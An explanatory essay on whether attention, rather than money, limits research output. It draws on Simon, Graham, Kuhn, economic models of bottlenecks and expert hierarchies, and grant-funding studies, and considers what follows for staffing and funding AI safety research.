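# Is attention the scarcest resource in research, and what follows for AI safety work?

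## What the claim says

Some researchers, managers and funders hold that attention is usually the scarcest resource in research, scarcer than money, equipment or working hours. They think a project or a whole field tends to stall because too few capable people are thinking hard about the right problem, and that more of this thinking would help more than more money.

The claim only makes sense if "scarcest" means most limiting. The scarcest resource is then the input that would raise output most if researchers had a little more of it, given how hard it is to get more. "Scarcest" can't mean smallest in quantity, because hours of thought and dollars have no common unit. Even a group with a tiny budget can be short of attention in this sense, if nobody in it has a good use for the next dollar.

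Attention here means focused thought on one problem, including thought between working sessions. Time means hours available for work, which can pass without any attention to the problem. Money means whatever a budget can buy, which in AI research includes computing power, the use of many specialised chips to train and run models. Money buys other people's time fairly directly, through salaries, but much of the disagreement is about whether it also buys their attention.

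AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers look for ways to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside them, and design safeguards that hold even when a model misbehaves. The field is small, so a few experienced people switching problems can noticeably change what it gets done. The systems it studies change within months, so if people take too long to think of, check or read a result, it may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

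The economists Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2025), in *The Economics of Attention*, propose counting attention as a basic factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital. They define it as the selective allocation of a mental resource that is scarce and rivalrous, meaning that thought used on one task is not available for another. This definition is much wider than the one above, since it covers even picking out the colour of a printed word. They warn that attention is a cascade of constraints at different stages of mental processing rather than a single constraint, but they think a single pool is often a good enough model for economic purposes. Talk of a researcher's "attention budget" relies on that simplification.

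### Simon on information and its readers

The usual starting point is *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) by Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He began with an example, reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015). His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood soon had plenty of rabbits. Whether rabbits are plentiful depends on how much lettuce there is for them, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

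Simon therefore thought that the people who receive information bear most of its cost. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the cost of reading it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of an organisation that overlooked this cost. A Foreign Office's teletypes fell behind whenever world events were lively, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could process the larger volume. Simon's rule for avoiding this mistake was that a new computer or unit reduces the information load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces.

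Simon's argument is persuasive without data, but that also limits what it can show. It shows that attention gets scarcer relative to information as information grows, but not that attention is scarcer than money. Simon was also writing about people who receive information, not people trying to produce a new result. His argument doesn't cover, for example, a mathematician who can't concentrate even when she is alone in a cabin with no post to read.

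Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed the talk with Simon, thought the picture was too simple even for readers. According to Caulfield, Deutsch said that paying attention to something means recognising what deserves notice, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result, which takes memory as well as focus. Deutsch therefore wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy, so that relevant information wouldn't be lost because one reader was overloaded. The objection applies fairly well to research, since reading a paper is only the first step in using it.

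### Graham and Kuhn on the top idea

Simon's newspaper calculation values attention by the time spent reading. Paul Graham, a programmer and a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, distinguishes attention from time in *The Top Idea in Your Mind* (2010). He starts from the experience of failing to solve a hard problem, then seeing the answer later while doing something else. He calls this effortless thinking "ambient thought" and suspects that hard problems require it. Most people, he thinks, have one top idea at any given time, the one their thoughts drift towards when left alone. That idea gets nearly all their ambient thought, leaving little for anything else. Because drifting thoughts are undirected by definition, people can influence them only indirectly, by choosing which situations to get into.

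Graham's main evidence is fundraising. He had noticed that start-ups got far less done once they began to look for investors, and he understood why when Y Combinator raised two funds of its own. Neither was difficult to raise, but the trouble was that he thought about money in the shower for months, not that meetings took up his time. He reports similar complaints from professors who feel they have become fundraisers who do a little research on the side. He thinks disputes have the same effect, and cites Isaac Newton, who complained in the 1670s that defending his theory of colours had made him a slave. Newton's biographer Richard Westfall found this excessive, since Newton had written only five replies, totalling fourteen printed pages, in a year. Graham sides with Newton because the quarrel kept returning to the top of Newton's mind, even though fourteen pages take little time to write.

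Graham's evidence is introspection and a pattern he saw in companies he knew. He did not count the hours that founders spent on investors, so lost time could explain more of the slowdown than he allows. The fundraising case also complicates the contrast between attention and money. If getting money drains attention, a researcher who complains of having no time to think may need a funder who pays promptly and asks for little.

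Laboratory psychology offers some support for the idea that people cannot divide their thought at will. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, wrote that a person can attend to only a few things at once. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe a 1957 experiment in which listeners who heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, could follow only one, but had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. The number of streams seems to matter more than the total amount of information. The same review includes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned nothing unless they did the main one perfectly. They protected the main task and used whatever capacity was left over, second by second, on the other, so people can share attention between tasks when one leaves some to spare. All of this concerns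 seconds of listening or responding, while Graham's claim is about what occupies a mind for weeks.

The phrase in the slogan comes from *Attention is your scarcest resource*, a July 2020 blog post by Ben Kuhn, who was then at the payments company Wave. Kuhn applied Graham's idea to his own failure as a new manager. Only a few people reported to him, so managing them did not fill his week, and he spent the rest of it programming. Even when he tried to think about his team in the shower, his mind went to software design. He made mistakes that made life harder for his team, felt guilty, and after a few months went back to being an engineer without a team.

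A second attempt didn't go well either. The third went acceptably, which Kuhn attributes to avoiding his earlier mistakes and to the engineering team growing so quickly that he moved straight to managing full-time, with nothing else to think about. His third attempt therefore differed from his first in experience and hours as well as in focus. The story fits the claim, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that he did better because he had more practice and was managing full-time instead of part-time.

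Kuhn generalises from his case by quoting the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart, who sorts knowledge workers into three tiers. Someone who gives the job less than 10% of their focus risks dismissal, someone who gives it 10% to 50% meets expectations and gets regular raises, and someone who gives it more than 50% becomes a "superstar". Kuhn gives no sample behind these numbers, no way to measure a percentage of focus and no measure of output. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people whose work is going well may enjoy thinking about it more and so give it more of their focus.

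Kuhn adds that a person can be more than half focused on only one thing at a time, or on nothing at all. Taken literally, this is true by arithmetic, because two shares of the same total cannot both exceed a half. The substantive claim is in his tiers, which imply that output rises steeply once one thing has most of a person's thought. Let f(a) be the output of a project that gets a share a of someone's attention, and suppose two projects are equally worthwhile. If f is a straight line through zero, two projects at half attention yield as much as one at full attention. If the earliest thinking on a project is the most valuable, splitting is better. Concentrating is better only if f(1) is greater than 2 × f(½). Kuhn's working rules, such as owing other people only one thing at a time, depend on that inequality, and his post gives no evidence for it beyond his own experience.

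"One thing" can also be a large project. In *How I've run major projects* (2025), Kuhn, by then at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he spent his few most productive weeks there coordinating urgent projects with many moving parts. A job made of fifty small questions can apparently serve as the top idea, provided that they all belong to one problem. Graham and Kuhn warn against having two problems that both matter to somebody.

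### Three claims under one slogan

People who repeat the slogan often conflate three claims about different people's attention, any one of which can be true even if the other two are false. The focus claim is that individual researchers get too little done because their thinking is scattered. The supervision claim is that there is too little senior attention, meaning the attention of people experienced enough to choose problems, supervise others and judge results. The absorption claim is that the researchers in a field, taken together, cannot notice, understand and build on the results they already produce.

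In *The high-order bit for my productivity*, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who designs tools for thinking, describes a day that illustrates the focus claim. He easily keeps five or six unbroken hours free each morning, but if his mind never settles on a particular problem, the day produces no meaningful creative progress. He is short of attention even though he has time. Suppose that he needs nobody's approval for his next step and that readers are waiting for whatever he finishes. Then neither more supervisors nor more readers would help him.

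Anthropic illustrates how the supervision claim could hold on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had 2,500 employees and a valuation of $380 billion, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, found it nearly impossible to weigh in on every technical and product decision. A later version of the article adds a funding round of $65 billion. Even if every employee were absorbed in a single problem and outsiders quickly took up everything the company published, work could still queue for the few people able to judge it, and the $65 billion would not shorten the queue by next week. Such a queue may not exist at Anthropic, because Amodei says that he instead spends a third or more of his time on company culture, and staff who share his aims may decide most questions well without him.

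The Foreign Office's printers illustrate the absorption claim. Even if diplomats abroad gave each dispatch their full concentration and experienced superiors checked every line, faster printers add nothing when the recipients cannot read any more. In a research field, the equivalent is a stack of sound, well-supervised papers that nobody connects, so later groups repeat the work or miss the result they needed. The supervision claim concerns the attention that goes into a piece of work before it counts as finished, while the absorption claim concerns the attention of everyone who might use it afterwards. The two overlap somewhat, since a journal's referee does some of both.

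Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. An experiment on interruptions is relevant to the focus claim but doesn't show whether a field has enough supervisors. Simon's argument is most relevant to absorption, somewhat relevant to supervision because supervisors receive reports, and barely relevant to whether a lone researcher can concentrate.

The remedies can work against each other. A senior researcher who guards her focus by declining to read other people's drafts gains attention for her own problem and takes it away from theirs. Researchers who concentrate better also write more, which gives the field more to read. Simon's test for new units applies here and to software. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz note that machine learning can either complement human attention or substitute for it. A program passes Simon's test if it reads a hundred papers and correctly points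 a researcher to the two that matter, but not if it helps her write ten more papers for others to read.

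## How to tell which resource limits research

Nearly every research group is short of both attention and money, so complaints about one of them don't show which is limiting. Economists compare inputs by their marginal products, the extra output from one more unit of an input while every other input stays the same. A related measure, the shadow price, applies to a resource in fixed supply. It is the extra output from one more unit once the group has rearranged everything else to make the best use of it. If some of the resource is already idle, its shadow price is zero.

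The test for a limiting resource is to find the cheapest way to get a little more of each input, then compare how much each increase raises output for its cost. If money can't buy more of an input, the comparison has to count what else it would take, such as years of training or stopping another project.

### Projects and senior hours

Suppose that a research project needs $120,000 and 80 hours of senior researchers' time a year. A group has $2.4 million and 1,200 senior hours a year. It can fund 20 projects but supervise only 15, so it runs 15 and leaves $600,000 unspent. Another $1.2 million for projects would also go unspent, whereas 80 more senior hours would let the group run one more project.

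Now the group hires a research manager for $150,000, who takes over enough hiring, scheduling and reporting to free 400 senior hours. The senior researchers can then supervise 20 projects, and the remaining $2.25 million pays for 18. Attention was the limit, and the group bought more of it for $375 per senior hour. Money is now the limit, because the group has 160 senior hours to spare but can't fund the projects that would use them. A second manager would only reduce the project budget.

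| Case | Projects it can fund | Projects it can supervise | Projects it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| $1.2 million more for projects | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| One research manager | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Two research managers | 17 | 25 | 17 |
| No manager, 50 senior hours per project | 20 | 24 | 20 |

Most of this depends on the figure of 80 hours. Sharing 1,200 senior hours among 20 projects gives each of them 60, so for the group without a manager, money becomes limiting once a project needs fewer than 60. If a project needs 62 hours, the group can supervise 19, so attention still limits it, but hiring a full-time manager would leave only enough money for 18. A group can therefore be right that attention is its limiting resource and still run fewer projects after paying for more of it, because management time comes in large blocks.

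The example counts attention in hours, which probably overstates the manager's value. If the 400 hours are freed twenty minutes at a time between meetings, they may add very little focused thought.

### Fixed proportions and substitutes

The arithmetic also assumes that research needs money and senior researchers' time in fixed proportions, so extra money can't make up for a lack of time, or the reverse. If the two were perfect substitutes, a group short of one could use more of the other. Most research falls between these extremes. For example, a junior researcher with a large computing budget can partly make up for a lack of supervision by running ten experiments when a good supervisor would have told her which one to run.

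Economists describe this range with a generalised average. Let A be attention and M be money, each measured relative to its starting level:

output = (½A^θ + ½M^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ (theta) sets how strongly the scarcer input limits output. When θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. When θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value. As θ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the smaller input, as it would if the inputs had to be used in fixed proportions.

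Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a version of this formula with many research tasks in place of two inputs. In his illustration, two inputs start at 1 and one grows without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2. If the inputs are money and attention, with θ = −1, doubling money alone raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 82%. After that tenfold increase, another 1% of money adds about 0.09% to output, while another 1% of attention adds 0.91%, so attention is ten times as limiting in percentage terms. More money still raises output, and its effect would fall to zero only if the two inputs had to be used in fixed proportions.

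It would help to know θ for attention and money. Jones cites estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. However, these estimates relied on variation in who worked together, not in their funding. They suggest that bottlenecks are common in research, but they don't show how well money can substitute for senior attention.

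### Experts who see only the hard problems

How many senior hours a project needs depends partly on who handles which problem. Luis Garicano (2000) modelled this for organisations in general in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. In his model, knowledge is held by people with limited time, and matching each problem with someone who knows how to solve it takes effort. A hierarchy is a natural way to organise work under these conditions. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who then spend their time only on what nobody below them could solve.

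A small increase in the share of problems that junior researchers solve themselves can let an expert support many more of them. As a simplified example, suppose each junior meets ten problems a week, and an expert has 20 hours a week for questions that take her half an hour each, so she can answer 40. If juniors solve 60% of their problems themselves, each brings her four a week, and she can support ten juniors. If they solve 80%, she can support 20, and if they solve 90%, she can support 40. Halving the time per question, perhaps by requiring a clear written summary first, would also double the number she can support.

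A group that complains of having too few senior people may instead have too few well-trained juniors. Money can buy some of the training juniors need, but training them also takes experts' time.

Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated a model of this kind on data from law offices. They concluded that hierarchy raises production by at least 30%, compared with offices whose lawyers don't divide work by difficulty. They call the effect substantial but not dramatic, since lawyers' problems are diverse and the solutions tend to be customised. Research problems are probably even more diverse and their solutions more customised, so 30% looks like an optimistic guess for research. The estimate also comes from a fitted model rather than a randomised experiment.

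A problem also reaches the expert only if the junior recognises that she can't solve it. A lawyer who doesn't know the answer to a client's question is usually aware of that, but a junior researcher may not notice that she has picked an unpromising question or that her measurement doesn't measure what she thinks it does. The expert then has to look for problems in work that seems fine, which raises the hours per project again.

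### The burden of knowledge

A field that can't stretch its experts further could train more of them. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argues that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge can't be handed over like a machine, because every person starts out knowing little and learns at a limited rate. Later generations must therefore study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

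Jones looked for these trends in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Age at first patent, his proxy for the end of education, rose by about 0.66 years per decade. He measured specialisation by how often lone inventors switched technical field between consecutive patents, and the probability of a switch fell by roughly 6% per decade. The age figures are the weakest, because he could find birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample.

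Jones was surprised to find that inventors in fields with more knowledge to master don't start noticeably later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories. Fields differ more in how narrowly people specialise and in team size, which ranges from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones's explanation is that people choose fields partly by expected income, so they won't study much longer for one field than for another that pays as well. When a field has more to learn, they learn a smaller part of it.

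Senior attention is specialized, so a field may have plenty of experienced people and still be held up by a shortage of one particular kind. An hour of Hoff's time, for example, could not replace an hour of Faggin's. Training also takes years, so more money does not quickly produce more senior attention, although a rise of 0.66 years per decade is too slow to explain a sudden shortage.

None of this shows that attention is scarcer than money. Money can pay for larger teams, and in Jones's model a growing population sustains progress even as each innovator contributes less. AI safety is also a young field with less to master. If his results carry over, we should expect its researchers to be less specialized and work in smaller teams than researchers in older fields, but not to be much younger.

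Cheap automation might interfere with training in another way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the work of apprentices and the future stock of expertise shrinks. In Garicano's terms, software that solves routine problems saves experts from handling them now, but it may also remove the practice juniors need to become experts. The argument is theoretical and assumes that juniors find no other way to learn.

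### When one stage holds back the rest

Jones (2025) calculates how much faster research would go if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. He assumes that non-labour inputs make up a third of research spending, roughly the share in official American and OECD figures, and sets θ to −1. Research would then go only 2.25 times as fast.

That number is the product of two equal gains. At θ = −1, machine tasks account for a third of the drag on progress, matching their share of spending, so removing that drag speeds progress up by a factor of 1.5. The group also no longer has to pay for machines, so it spends that money on researchers. This gives it 50% more research labour, which speeds progress up by another factor of 1.5.

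People who think attention is scarcest would dispute the gain from hiring, because it assumes that a group can hire as many suitable researchers as it can afford at the going wage. If there are no more to hire, the freed money can't be spent on hiring and the total gain stops at 1.5. Jones's model makes the same assumption, which is why doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress in it. He justifies fixed wages on the grounds that research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for research labour in general, but much less so for a small field that needs a few particular people. The budget is the only resource in fixed supply in his model, so the model can't show that attention is scarcer than money.

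Jones shows how strongly the remaining human tasks limit progress. With infinitely good machines, automating a quarter of what human researchers now do would speed progress up at most fourfold, while automating 90% could speed it up 225-fold. He expects larger gains in pure mathematics or software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, than in drug development or particle physics. AI safety research often resembles software in this respect, though it also needs people to judge whether a result applies to systems that don't exist yet.

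Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use "bottleneck" in a milder sense. They divide research into finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test and testing it, and they multiply the productivities of these four stages. Doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles output, however bad the others are, so a poor stage lowers output but doesn't cap the benefit of improving the rest. Gains in the first three stages are limited because productivity there is essentially a chance of success, which can't exceed one. A team that already finds a good question in half of all periods can at most double its output by getting better at finding questions.

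Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, applies these stages to chip design. He says AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours, which leaves questions, ideas, fabrication and reliability testing as the bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues also cite Cavalli's 2024 study of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes using AI. Specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. Faster prediction raised the demand for human attention, and the laboratories met at least some of that demand with money.

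That option may not exist where people give their attention without pay. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models peer review on the assumption that reviewers volunteer more time when they expect a paper to contribute more. AI makes papers easier to produce, which helps weaker researchers imitate stronger ones. If reviewers then expect less from each paper, they could volunteer less time just as the number of papers grows.

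Attention might also stop being the limit. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people, and examines what would then limit science. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but the scarcest resource can change over time, so any answer about which one it is needs to say what date it applies to.

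### If money can't buy attention

Money can increase the attention a field gets, though people often conclude that money doesn't matter because it can't buy attention. It's partly true that it can't. Paying a researcher more won't make her focus on a problem, and Graham's founders found that raising money distracted them from their work. But a salary can bring another person's attention to the problem, and a manager can remove some of the things that compete for it. Worldwide, the salary may only move attention from one problem to another, but the field that receives it still gains.

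Even if the premise were wholly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a shadow price of zero applies to the next dollar and we can infer very little from it about the value of the first million. In the worked example, an extra dollar for projects is worthless only because the group already has more than it can use. Cutting its budget by a quarter, to $1.8 million, wouldn't reduce its output. Halving the budget would leave enough for ten projects and reduce output by a third.

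When money can buy attention at some price, a shortage of attention adds to a project's cost. If the group could keep freeing senior hours at $375 each, the 80 hours for another project would cost $30,000, raising the project's total cost by 25%, from $120,000 to $150,000. In a group where each manager freed only 40 hours, a senior hour would cost $3,750 and the project $420,000. Attention limits both groups, but a donor should treat them very differently. Neither price would hold forever, because managers can only free the hours that senior people now spend on work a manager could do.

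Because training senior researchers takes years, money may buy hardly any more of their attention this year but a fair amount within ten years. A funder who expects the important work to happen soon therefore has more reason to treat the supply as fixed.

The slogan that attention is the scarcest resource is defensible as a claim about how to spend money. On this version, funding ordinary projects does little when supervisors have no spare time, and paying to free up or train supervisors does more.

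### What each kind of study would have to find

Studies of grants come closest to a direct test, because a grant changes a group's money and leaves most other things alone. If attention is the limiting resource, extra money for ordinary project costs should add little to the group's research, even after several years. Money that frees attention, for instance by paying for a manager or sparing scientists a round of applications, should add more per dollar. A large gain from ordinary project money would be evidence that attention isn't the limit. A gain from unrestricted money is harder to interpret, because the group may have spent it on a manager. If extra money adds nothing, the group could be short of attention, but it could also lack data or good ideas.

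Experiments on interruption would support the focus claim only if they found that people doing work similar to research lose more time than the interruption itself lasts, and don't make up the loss later. Kuhn's advice to concentrate on one thing needs a stronger result, that full attention to a project yields more than twice as much as half attention. Comparing attention with money would also require estimating the cost of preventing interruptions.

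Time records and publication histories cover real research over years, but scientists choose how to spend their time, and productive ones may get both more uninterrupted time and larger teams. A convincing study would follow the same scientists before and after something outside their control split their attention, such as an unexpected administrative post. Their output would have to fall by more than the lost hours alone would explain. To show that senior attention is scarce, a study would have to find that students do worse when their supervisor takes on more of them, while funding per student stays the same.

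AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, allow an unusually clear test because they can expand research at low cost without adding senior people. If senior attention is the limit, using more agents should produce many more drafts and much more code, but far fewer additional results that survive expert checking. An extra hour of expert checking should also add more than the same money spent on computing. If sound results increased in proportion to computing, senior attention would not be the limit for that kind of research.

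Comparing the quality of AI and human papers doesn't show which resource limits research. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes about 71% of the gap between AI-generated and human economics papers to the quality of ideas and 29% to execution. Only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both. Choosing questions may still not be the limiting input, because the larger gap may also take more resources to close. To find out, researchers would need to vary how many hours an expert spends choosing questions and measure how much the papers improve.

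Reports from inside a field are useful only if they contain a trade-off. Someone who says that her field needs more mentors hasn't said what she would give up to get one. A survey can reveal such trade-offs. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used what a nationally representative sample of researchers would pay for various inputs to infer how productive those researchers believe they are. Those beliefs can be wrong, but the estimated productivities were very uneven, and they calculate that allocating the current budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. If so, no single shadow price fits all of science, and an extra dollar or hour may be nearly worthless in one group and very valuable in another.

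In AI safety, the equivalent evidence would be that funders have unspent money but turn away good applicants because nobody can supervise them. The evidence would be stronger if the funders could say how much of that money they would give up for one more supervisor.

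## What extra money does for research

If attention limits research, a scientist who gets extra money should achieve little more than an equally good scientist who doesn't. Funders almost never give out money at random, so economists look for funding rules that come close to it, usually a cut-off. A funder ranks its applicants and funds them in order until the budget runs out, so the last few applicants funded are probably much like the first few rejected.

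### Just above and just below the line

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), the economists Jacob and Lefgren studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's funder of medical research. They examined every application for its standard research grant from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years. That was a 7% increase, so these scientists would apparently have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant.

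The small effect of the $1.7 million is weaker evidence for the attention claim than it first appears, because a scientist who misses an NIH grant may find money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren think the effect fits a competitive market for research funding, in which a scientist good enough to come close at NIH can often get funded by someone else.

The grant's effect on papers is the return per dollar multiplied by the difference in total funding between winners and losers, and that difference may be much less than $1.7 million. If the losers raise $1.4 million elsewhere, for example, the winners have only $300,000 more, so the extra paper costs $300,000. Winners can also narrow the gap by no longer applying to other funders once they have the NIH money. The 7% is therefore a decent estimate of what a scientist loses when one funder turns her down, but a much less reliable guide to what would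 happen if all funders cut their budgets at once.

Knowing how much money the losers ended up with would help separate the two explanations. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* tracked the research income of British applicants for early-career medical awards. It weighted winners and losers to resemble each other on recorded characteristics. After this weighting, the two groups published at practically the same rate and were cited about equally often. However, the winners brought in much more research income, about 0.6 standard deviations more in total and 1.2 more as the lead scientist on a project.

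In the British case, the losers caught up in papers but not in money, as we'd expect if attention were the limit. If the award panels spotted talent that the records don't show, the winners should have done better even without the awards, which makes the absence of a gap more surprising. But the winners may have taken on more expensive research, where each paper costs more and takes longer, and a count of papers wouldn't show that.

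Extra money may also do more for some researchers than for others. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, a commentary, argues that NIH loses output by concentrating its grants on relatively few people. It draws on two studies from within NIH that measured how many papers and citations each additional dollar yielded for investigators with different amounts of funding. A limit on attention would explain such a loss fairly well, because a lead scientist who gets a fourth grant has no more hours to supervise it, while giving the money to someone else adds another lead scientist's attention. But scientists with large budgets may also work on more expensive problems, and neither study assigned the money at random.

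### When the money had nearly vanished

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left a very large scientific workforce with almost no funding. Laboratories deteriorated, some lost water or telephone service, and many scientists went months without pay. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 26,000 scientists who did basic research $500 each in cash. That was about a year's salary, though one scientist remembered earning $7 a month.

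Soros wanted the money out quickly, so the foundation used a simple rule. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, had a low income, hadn't spent long abroad, and promised to spend most of 1993 on their research. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, noticed that this rule separated people with nearly identical records. In her example, two physicists each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper, which appeared in 1988 for the first physicist and 1987 for the second. Only the first was eligible.

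Between 1994 and 1997, scientists who were barely eligible published about 0.4 more papers each than those who just missed the cut-off. But many eligible scientists never applied, so eligibility raised the share who got a grant by only 15 percentage points. If the grants caused the whole difference, each grant produced about 2.6 papers by Ganguli's calculation (roughly 0.4 divided by 0.15). Using regressions, she estimated the effect at 1.9 papers, compared with an average of 1.7 among scientists who just missed the cut-off. For 1998 to 2002, she estimated an effect of 2.9 papers, compared with an average of 1.9. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), also concludes that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off.

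Dividing by 0.15 also magnifies errors. If something other than the grant caused 0.1 of the 0.4 papers, the estimated effect of a grant would be too high by about two thirds of a paper. Ganguli could only measure distance from the cut-off in whole years and had to match grant recipients to publications by name, because the original applications no longer exist. Still, her checks are reassuring. Eligible and ineligible scientists published at similar rates before 1993, and she found no jump when she repeated the procedure around a threshold of four papers, which did not affect eligibility.

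Many recipients spent the $500 on living expenses. The grants kept people in science who would otherwise have left, particularly outside Moscow, where wages were lower and other funding was scarcer. A physicist who leaves for a job in trade no longer gives physics her attention, so for these scientists a small amount of money was a condition for giving research any attention at all.

In the Soviet case, the foundation also gave another $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists, who had to divide it among the members of their teams. The leaders published more afterwards, even though the money went to other people. Ganguli takes this as a sign that team members make each other more productive. In Garicano's terms, the money may have let senior scientists get more out of the same attention. The evidence is weaker than for the individual grants, because Ganguli compared the winners with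 similar scientists who had slightly lower scores, rather than comparing scientists on either side of a known cut-off.

The American and Soviet results are compatible. In the averaging formula above, an extra 1% of money adds 0.09% to output after funding has risen tenfold, but about 0.91% after funding has been cut to a tenth of its starting level. Ganguli similarly argues that returns are high when funding is low. Jacob and Lefgren's applicants, who had several funders to choose from, were near the level where extra money adds little, and the Soviet scientists were near the level where it adds a lot. Neither study identifies the level of funding at which attention replaces money as the limit.

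### Fewer conditions, and more money for a whole field

Money with few conditions might free some attention as well as pay for projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, is the best-known comparison. It compares leading biomedical scientists who had grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with leading scientists who had NIH grants. The HHMI scientists published more heavily cited papers, but also more that hardly anyone cited, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research.

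HHMI grants are larger and longer than NIH grants and generally have fewer constraints, as Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. The comparison therefore can't show which of these made the difference, or whether freedom from grant applications improves research. HHMI also chooses whom to fund, and it may be good at spotting people who were about to do something unusual. If its money mainly helped scientists concentrate, we'd expect fewer poor papers. But HHMI's scientists wrote more little-cited papers, which looks more like a greater willingness to take risks.

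Myers and Tham asked professors how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and varied the grant's size and length at random. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they already had tenure. Most of HHMI's scientists had permanent posts or were clearly on their way to one, so the HHMI result may not carry over to a young researcher on a two-year contract, and many AI safety researchers are in that position.

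All these studies compare individual scientists, who can gain at each other's expense. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues instead studied what happens when a whole research area gets more money. They used quirks in NIH's peer-review rules that sometimes give one area more money than another for reasons unrelated to how promising each is. They linked NIH spending to patents that drug and biotechnology companies obtained between 1980 and 2012. Areas that got more public money went on to generate more private patents.

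This result is harder to reconcile with the attention claim than the 7% is. If a fixed supply of attention limited each area, extra money would have barely changed the number of patents. The claim could still be true if the money drew scientists from other areas, because attention would then still be scarce across medicine as a whole. Patents are also only one product of research, and companies take them out for commercial reasons, so the study doesn't show whether money did as much for research not aimed at a product.

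### How much money professors would give up for a longer grant

Myers and Tham tried to find out what scientists thought was holding them back, which publications and patents don't show, by asking professors to trade one feature of a grant against another. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 large American research institutions. Only 3.3% completed the survey, which left a sample of 4,175 professors who do research. Their funding and publication records looked much like those of professors who didn't reply.

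In the main experiment, an anonymous donor offers the professor a choice of two grants. The first lasts between two and five years and pays between $100,000 and $2 million, with both figures drawn at random. The second lasts between six and ten years, and the professor says how much it would need to pay to be as attractive to her as the first. She can't extend either grant, and she loses any money she hasn't spent by the end.

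On average, the first grant offered $782,000 over 3.5 years. The second lasted eight years, and professors would have accepted an average of $607,000 for it. They were therefore willing to give up only about $39,000 for each extra year.

To get a more general measure, Myers and Tham assumed that the value v of a grant to a researcher depends on its amount A and its duration D:

v = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

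Here α (alpha) is how much that researcher values grants in general, and γ (gamma) is the weight on amount, between 0 and 1. A γ of 1 would mean that professors cared only about the amount. If two grants are equally attractive, then α cancels out, and the amount of the second must be

A₂ = A₁ × (D₁/D₂)^((1−γ)/γ)

The γ that best fitted the answers was 0.77, which Myers and Tham round to 0.8. With a weight of 0.8, a professor values a 1% larger grant as much as one that lasts 4% longer. Using the unrounded figure, a professor with the average first grant of $782,000 over 3.5 years would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for an extra year.

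The figure depends somewhat on a few respondents who would give up a lot of money. It falls to $54,000 without the 1% most willing to do so, and to $34,000 without the top 10%. Myers and Tham summarise these estimates as about $50,000 a year. They didn't pay respondents according to their answers, so a professor deciding about a real grant might choose differently.

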